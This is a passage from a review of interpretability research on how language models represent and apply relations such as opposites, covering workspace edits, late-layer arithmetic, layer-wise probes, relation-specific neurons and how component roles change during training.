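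Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the cognitive neuroscientists whose theory of a workspace in the brain inspired the study, had asked for a test of this kind. In their part of the commentary, Dehaene and colleagues say that an early draft had not shown all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. They also suspect that the figure of 25 overstates the workspace's capacity, since several words can represent one idea, as "big" and "bigger" do on the antonym prompt.

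Another experiment, modelled on a test used with people, separates two functions of the same word vector. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to name either the country described or a different one. When the researchers removed the vector for "France" between 75% and 92% of the model's depth, the model became less likely to output "France" under both instructions. When they removed it between 38% and 54%, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often when asked for a different country. The vector acts like a decision to output the word in the later layers, while in the earlier ones it provides information that the model can use in other ways, including to avoid the word.

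### Calculations that finish late

The late layers calculate as well as help to choose words. Claude Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The lens ranks 21 first at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers then changed one intermediate value at a time, using average differences between states instead of lens vectors. Changing 21 altered the answer only when they made the change at around 71% depth, and changing 42 did so only at around 79%. So the model performs the last addition in roughly the final fifth of its layers.

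A model may therefore apply a relation later when more steps come before it. For example, if the model first had to work out which word to find the opposite of, it could apply the antonym relation later than it does for "The opposite of small is". Smaller models apply some relations late even when only one step is needed, as GPT-2 Medium does with capitals and GPT-2 Small does with comparisons of years.

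The arithmetic result needs more evidence from other models. Nanda could not reproduce it in Qwen 3.6 27B and thinks this could be because the model is weaker or the experiment had a mistake.

### One operand for several relations

If the workspace holds the operand in a shared format, a single edit to the operand should change the answers to questions about many relations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes four prompts about France. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency.

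The edit exchanges the amounts of two lens vectors in the state and leaves the rest alone:

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V$ contains the vectors for "France" and "China", $c$ lists how much of each the state contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries. If the state contains 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China", the edit removes 4 units of "France" and adds 4 of "China".

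The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four relations for each. The edit put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 cases at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but in none of the 48 for number words. It tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space, so the model may represent numbers in another format.

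Anthropic argues that all four answers would not have changed together if the model stored the country separately for capitals, languages, continents and currencies. That doesn't quite follow, because the vector for "France" could overlap with the vectors for "Paris", "French" and "Europe", and the edit would then change several answers directly. A related experiment makes this explanation less likely for Claude. It used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "spider" in a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, edits to the intermediate word worked 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they took effect at earlier layers than edits to the answer itself. If they worked only because the intermediate word's vector contained part of the answer, both kinds of edit should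 have taken effect at the same layers.

On factual questions in Qwen 3.6 27B, however, editing the answer worked better than editing the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy to show a separate step, because pairs like France and Paris are so closely related in that model.

The results for countries are consistent with Claude storing the operand once and getting the relation from the rest of the prompt. None of the 16 relations tested applied to adjectives, so the test doesn't show whether "small" works the same way for its opposite, superlative and translation.

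### Whether opposites need the workspace

The researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position over a range of layers to test what the model can do without the workspace. They kept the vectors for words already among the ten most likely outputs, so that the model could still give its answer.

After the researchers removed the vectors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding the odd one out. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to almost zero when they removed the vectors over the widest range of layers. Its performance at translating, completing analogies, summarizing and answering trivia questions also fell well below that of the smaller, intact Claude Haiku 4.5. It did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its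 steps.

None of the 14 tasks in this comparison involved producing antonyms, and the most similar tasks give conflicting evidence about whether that needs the workspace. Performance dropped on completing analogies, which requires finding a relation and applying it to a new word. The researchers count recalling a single fact among the tasks that don't need the workspace, which would suggest that completing "The opposite of small is" doesn't need it either. But trivia scores also dropped, which makes that category less clear-cut. Replacing "big" with "long" on the Chinese prompt shows that the J-space can redirect an answer, but not that the model would fail without it.

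The effect of this procedure might depend on the language of the prompt. In English, "big" is both the result of the relation and a likely output, so the procedure would leave it in place. In Chinese, it would probably remove the English "big" but leave 大, and the model would have to produce the answer another way. It could do so through attention heads that map a word directly to its opposite.

The model can also choose the output language without the J-space. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello", but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. So the appearance of "Chinese" in the readings for the antonym prompt does not prove that the word determines the answer's language.

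The distance between the words may also matter. Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing associations over a delay, and Dehaene and colleagues report a preliminary result. The model read sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". Removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when many words came between the two, but not when they were next to each other.

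## How concentrated relations are across layers and neurons

A model could represent a relation such as opposites mainly in its middle layers, or spread it over most of its layers. It could also represent the relation in a small number of neurons. Researchers have looked for "relation layers" by training a probe at every layer, and for "relation neurons" by searching the feed-forward layers one unit at a time.

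### Probes at every layer

At the best layer of each model, the probes that Diera and Scherp trained on word pairs reached these accuracies:

| Relation | Pythia-70M (6 layers) | GPT-2 (12 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| More specific terms | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| More general terms | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |

Antonyms were the easiest relation in all three models. Diera and Scherp call synonyms the hardest, but in Llama synonyms and more general terms are tied within the margin of error, and synonyms did better on average across layers.

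No layer stands out in any of the models, and the best one beat the average layer by only 2 to 9 percentage points. Diera and Scherp place most of the signal in the middle layers because of their weighted average of layer numbers, the centre of mass:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \ell\, a_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} a_\ell}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. Dividing the result by $L-1$ puts the first layer at 0 and the last at 1. The centre of mass was close to 0.5 for every relation in every model.

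A model with five layers is enough to show the problem with this measure. The accuracies below are invented.

| Profile | Accuracy at layers 0 to 4 | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best in the middle | 0.80, 0.90, 0.98, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Worst in the middle | 0.98, 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Steady decline | 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82 | 0.48 |
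| First layer only | 1.00, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.28 |

Any symmetrical profile gives 0.5, even one where the middle layers perform worst. In the last row, the probe does no better than guessing after the first layer, but its scores on those later layers still pull the result towards the middle. A value near 0.5 is therefore hardly evidence that relations are concentrated in the middle layers. Diera and Scherp also conclude that there are no unique "relation layers", which their data support much better.

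The layers looked less alike when the wording changed. Diera and Scherp trained the Llama probes on three sentence templates and tested them on a new one ("A occurs with B"). Averaged over relations, accuracy across all layers fell from 72% to 47%, while accuracy at the best layer rose from 84% to 92%. Perhaps only some layers represent the relation in a way that doesn't depend on the wording. But the difference could also come from how the best layer was chosen. It seems to be chosen separately for each relation, and the new wording may have made the probes unreliable. A probe that labeled nearly every pair an antonym at one layer would score close to 100% on antonyms, and one that labeled nearly every pair a synonym at another layer would do the same for synonyms.

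### Whether prefixes explain the antonym score

WordNet, the dictionary database that supplied the word pairs, lists "unhappy" as the antonym of "happy". A probe could recognize such a pair from the prefix alone, without any information about meaning. Diera and Scherp kept the words in the training and test sets separate, but this doesn't remove the shortcut, since "un-" and "in-" attach to words in both sets. The input to their probes was also an average over all the tokens in the sentence, which would include a prefix if it were its own token. They don't describe a check for pairs that share a stem.

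Prefixes probably don't fully explain the accuracy on antonyms, which rose from 68% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. A model shouldn't need 8 billion parameters to spot a prefix. But a larger model might also represent spelling more clearly. Repeating the experiment without pairs like "happy" and "unhappy" would test how much prefixes matter.

Diera and Scherp's interventions don't show whether the features behind the probe's antonym classifications encode antonymy or only a shared stem. In Llama, they inserted 256 of a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features into the states for unrelated pairs. When the probe had to choose one of the four relations, the share it classified as antonyms rose by 79 percentage points. Removing the features from real antonym pairs changed the probe's classification for 62% of them. However, they chose those features for their large weights in the probe,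 so a change in classification is close to guaranteed. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect, which confirms only that the probe relies on the chosen ones.

### Opposites in separate sentences

In these experiments the model read both words in one sentence, so it could work out how they were related before the probe read its state. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, instead took the two words from different sentences. Their probe therefore had to find the relation in two states that the model had computed independently. For words $w$ and $v$ with states $e_w$ and $e_v$, it gives each relation $r$ the score

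$$z_r = e_w^{\top} W_r\, e_v$$

and picks the relation with the highest one. Training learns one matrix $W_r$ per relation.

A probe of this form can in principle represent opposites. If $W_r$ flips one coordinate, as the toy antonym head does, "hot" scores higher with "cold" than with itself. Swapping the two words doesn't change the score, which is correct for a symmetric relation.

The probe did badly on real states. Cao and colleagues measured its F1 score, which combines the share of antonym pairs it found with the share of its reported pairs that were correct, and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 0.15 for antonyms, 0.10 for synonyms, and between 0.21 and 0.27 for the four asymmetric relations, such as the one between a whole and its parts.

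Ordinary word vectors from fastText, which are the same in every sentence, scored 0.16 on antonyms, slightly more than Llama. FastText builds a word's vector from the vectors of its parts, so "ability" and "inability" have similar vectors because they are spelled similarly. This again suggests that word form matters. Cao and colleagues' related explanation is that antonymy holds between particular words as well as between meanings, and fastText vectors contain especially rich information about which word they represent.

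Llama may represent opposites better than the score of 0.15 indicates. The main results use the last of the model's 32 layers, where the state has to help predict the next word. The data also contained only 125 distinct antonym pairs, all of them nouns, although each pair appeared in many sentences. That is very little for learning a matrix with almost 17 million entries. The result does suggest that a model's 98% on antonyms depends heavily on seeing the two words together.

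### One peak or two

The layers where features are easiest to read can also change with the size of the model. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained classifiers at every layer on short texts such as "A church and organ". In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, features of single objects, such as whether something is edible, were easiest to read at layers 2 to 7. Whether two things were related was easiest to read at layers 8 to 12, and whether a four-word analogy was valid at layers 10 to 15. People often assume this progression from simple to abstract when they describe language models.

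The 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had two peaks for both relations and analogies, one at layers 12 to 16 and another at layers 25 to 33. The peaks were clearer in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers than in the residual stream. The second peak, at 31–41% of the model's depth, is about where the smaller model had its only peak (29–43%). The first peak, at 15–20%, is well before the middle third.

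Bogdan also put about 100 words of unrelated text after the word pair and read the state at the last word of that text. The relation was still detectable, but in deeper layers. In the 70B model it was strongest around layer 33, close to the second peak. Bogdan speculates that the first peak reflects processing within a phrase and the second reflects a process that collects information from the whole text. Even if that is wrong, the depth at which a relation is easiest to read depends on how far back the words are, so no single layer is "the relation layer", even for one model and one relation.

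In the second half of the larger model, accuracy on the attention outputs zigzagged from one layer to the next. Bogdan interprets this as coordination between neighbouring layers, and reports a correlation of −0.33 between successive changes in accuracy. That correlation is weak evidence by itself. If every layer had the same true accuracy, random measurement error alone would produce a correlation of about −0.5, because each unusually high value would create a rise followed by a fall. Stronger evidence is that the same layers tended to have high or low accuracy in different experiments, with an average correlation of 0.31 in the 70B model and 0.06 in the small one.

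The larger model had also been trained to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Whether a church is related to an organ is also a much vaguer question than whether two words are opposites.

### Neurons for a single relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity it is applied to. They tested 12 factual relations, such as a company's chief executive and a star's constellation, in Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and Llama-2-13B (40 layers). For each relation, they measured how well every feed-forward neuron's average output on a prompt distinguished that relation from the other 11, and kept the 3,000 best, or about 0.36% of the units they counted in the 7B model. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers.

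They then set these neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on the same relations, using operands that weren't in the search. Accuracy fell for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the operands were new, the neurons can't just store individual facts.

These neurons could still be detecting words in the question. The prompts for a relation share a template, so a neuron that responds to "CEO" would separate questions about chief executives from all the others. Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy when Liu and colleagues asked the questions in other languages, so the neurons affect more than English wording. But removing a neuron for the concept of a chief executive would also lower accuracy across languages, and that neuron might only register what the question is about.

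Some relations depend on far fewer neurons than others. Removing 50 neurons lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, the model kept about 20% accuracy after losing 50,000. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers need fewer neurons. If so, opposites should be among the relations that need the most, since almost any adjective can be the answer, but the study included no relation of that kind.

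Much of the spread across neurons seems to be redundancy. Liu and colleagues looked at 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but incorrectly without the top 3,000. When they removed only the neurons ranked 1,001 to 3,000, the model failed on 25 of the questions. For the other 78, either group of neurons was enough, and this redundancy makes it hard to measure which neurons are necessary.

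Relations also share neurons. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position had 297 neurons in common, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the 7B model, removing the neurons of five other relations improved accuracy on questions about people's mothers, though some of these gains may be noise because each relation had 50 test facts. These side effects also differed in the 13B model, so a list of relation neurons from one model is of little use for understanding another.

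### Circuits built from neurons

Many researchers prefer learned features to neurons because they expect a single neuron to mix unrelated concepts. In their study of subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues traced part of neurons' poor reputation to a choice of where to measure. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, a vector whose separate coordinates have no special role. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the layer, just before the final matrix multiplication. Each of these numbers has been through its own nonlinear step, which gives training a reason to line concepts up with individual neurons. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the outputs. (Liu and colleagues counted both kinds as neurons, which may have made relations look more spread out than they are.)

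The rest of the improvement came from a better way of ranking neurons. This method treats the nonlinear steps as fixed at their values for the current prompt, so it needs one backward pass through the model instead of ten. Together, the two changes produced the circuit of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. But that task is a choice between two forms of a verb, while producing an opposite means choosing from a large vocabulary.

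The same approach, applied to the antonym questions in nine languages, found neurons that matter for one word but hardly for the others. For each word, the table lists the neuron with the largest positive contribution and gives that contribution as a share of the combined logits of the model's top five tokens. Layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Question asks for the opposite of | Layer | Contribution for this word | Contribution for other words |
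|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 26 | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| slow | 25 | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| cold | 24 | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| hot | 22 | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| big | 27 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| small | 26 | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Arora and colleagues describe the neurons for words as lying in the early and middle layers, but these six are all in the last third of the model. They may well promote the answer rather than recognize the word in the question. Every question about "big" has "small" as its answer, so the analysis can't distinguish a neuron that recognizes "big" from one that promotes "small". The automatic label of the neuron for "big" mentions phrases for something small or medium, which is consistent with the neuron promoting "small". If the six neurons do promote answers, the early and middle layers identify the operand and its scale, and a different late neuron helps produce each answer.

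The label of one neuron in layer 19, "tokens suggesting duality or contrast", suggests that it might represent the antonym relation itself, but the neuron contributed nothing on questions about size and counted slightly against the answer on questions about speed. A real antonym neuron would also have been hard to confirm, because all 54 questions ask for an opposite, and a neuron active on all of them might just represent the request for a one-word answer. Synonym questions would provide a comparison, much as Liu and colleagues compared each relation with the other 11.

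### How roles change during training

Which components handle a relation may also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 training snapshots of the 32-layer OLMo-7B, using 160 facts from ten relations. For every token in a statement such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", they traced the prediction backwards and kept the attention heads and feed-forward layers whose contribution exceeded a threshold. A component had a general role if it contributed to predicting tokens throughout the sentences. It had a relation role if it contributed to the answers for a relation but not to the rest of the text, and a fact role if it did so only for particular facts.

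After 20 billion tokens of training, 113 of the 1,024 heads were active. Of these, 94 were general and only eight had a relation role. As training continued, the number of active heads grew to 423, including 233 general heads, 78 for relations and 99 for single facts. The model thus started with heads that help with almost any text and added specialized ones later. Yin and Steinhardt found a similar order for induction heads and function-vector heads, although they used a different test.

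Specialized heads changed roles more often than general ones. From one snapshot to the next, 95% of general heads kept their role, compared with 72% of relation heads and 48% of fact heads. When a relation head changed, it was about as likely to become general as to narrow to single facts. Heads in layers 10 to 18 switched less often than those in early and late layers, so the middle of the model may settle first.

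Hakimi and colleagues stress that the fact heads in the last snapshot had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the finished model. But that snapshot comes after 838 billion of the finished model's 2,731 billion training tokens, so more than two thirds of the training was still to come.

Feed-forward layers mostly kept a general role. Many shifted to relation roles at around 150 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, but they rarely stayed specialized. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this apparent stability may come from their method, which treats each feed-forward layer as one unit. A layer with thousands of neurons will contribute to almost every token, even if different neurons are responsible each time. The method therefore could not detect the relation neurons that Liu and colleagues found. Nobody has yet tracked such neurons, or the heads that produce opposites, through training.
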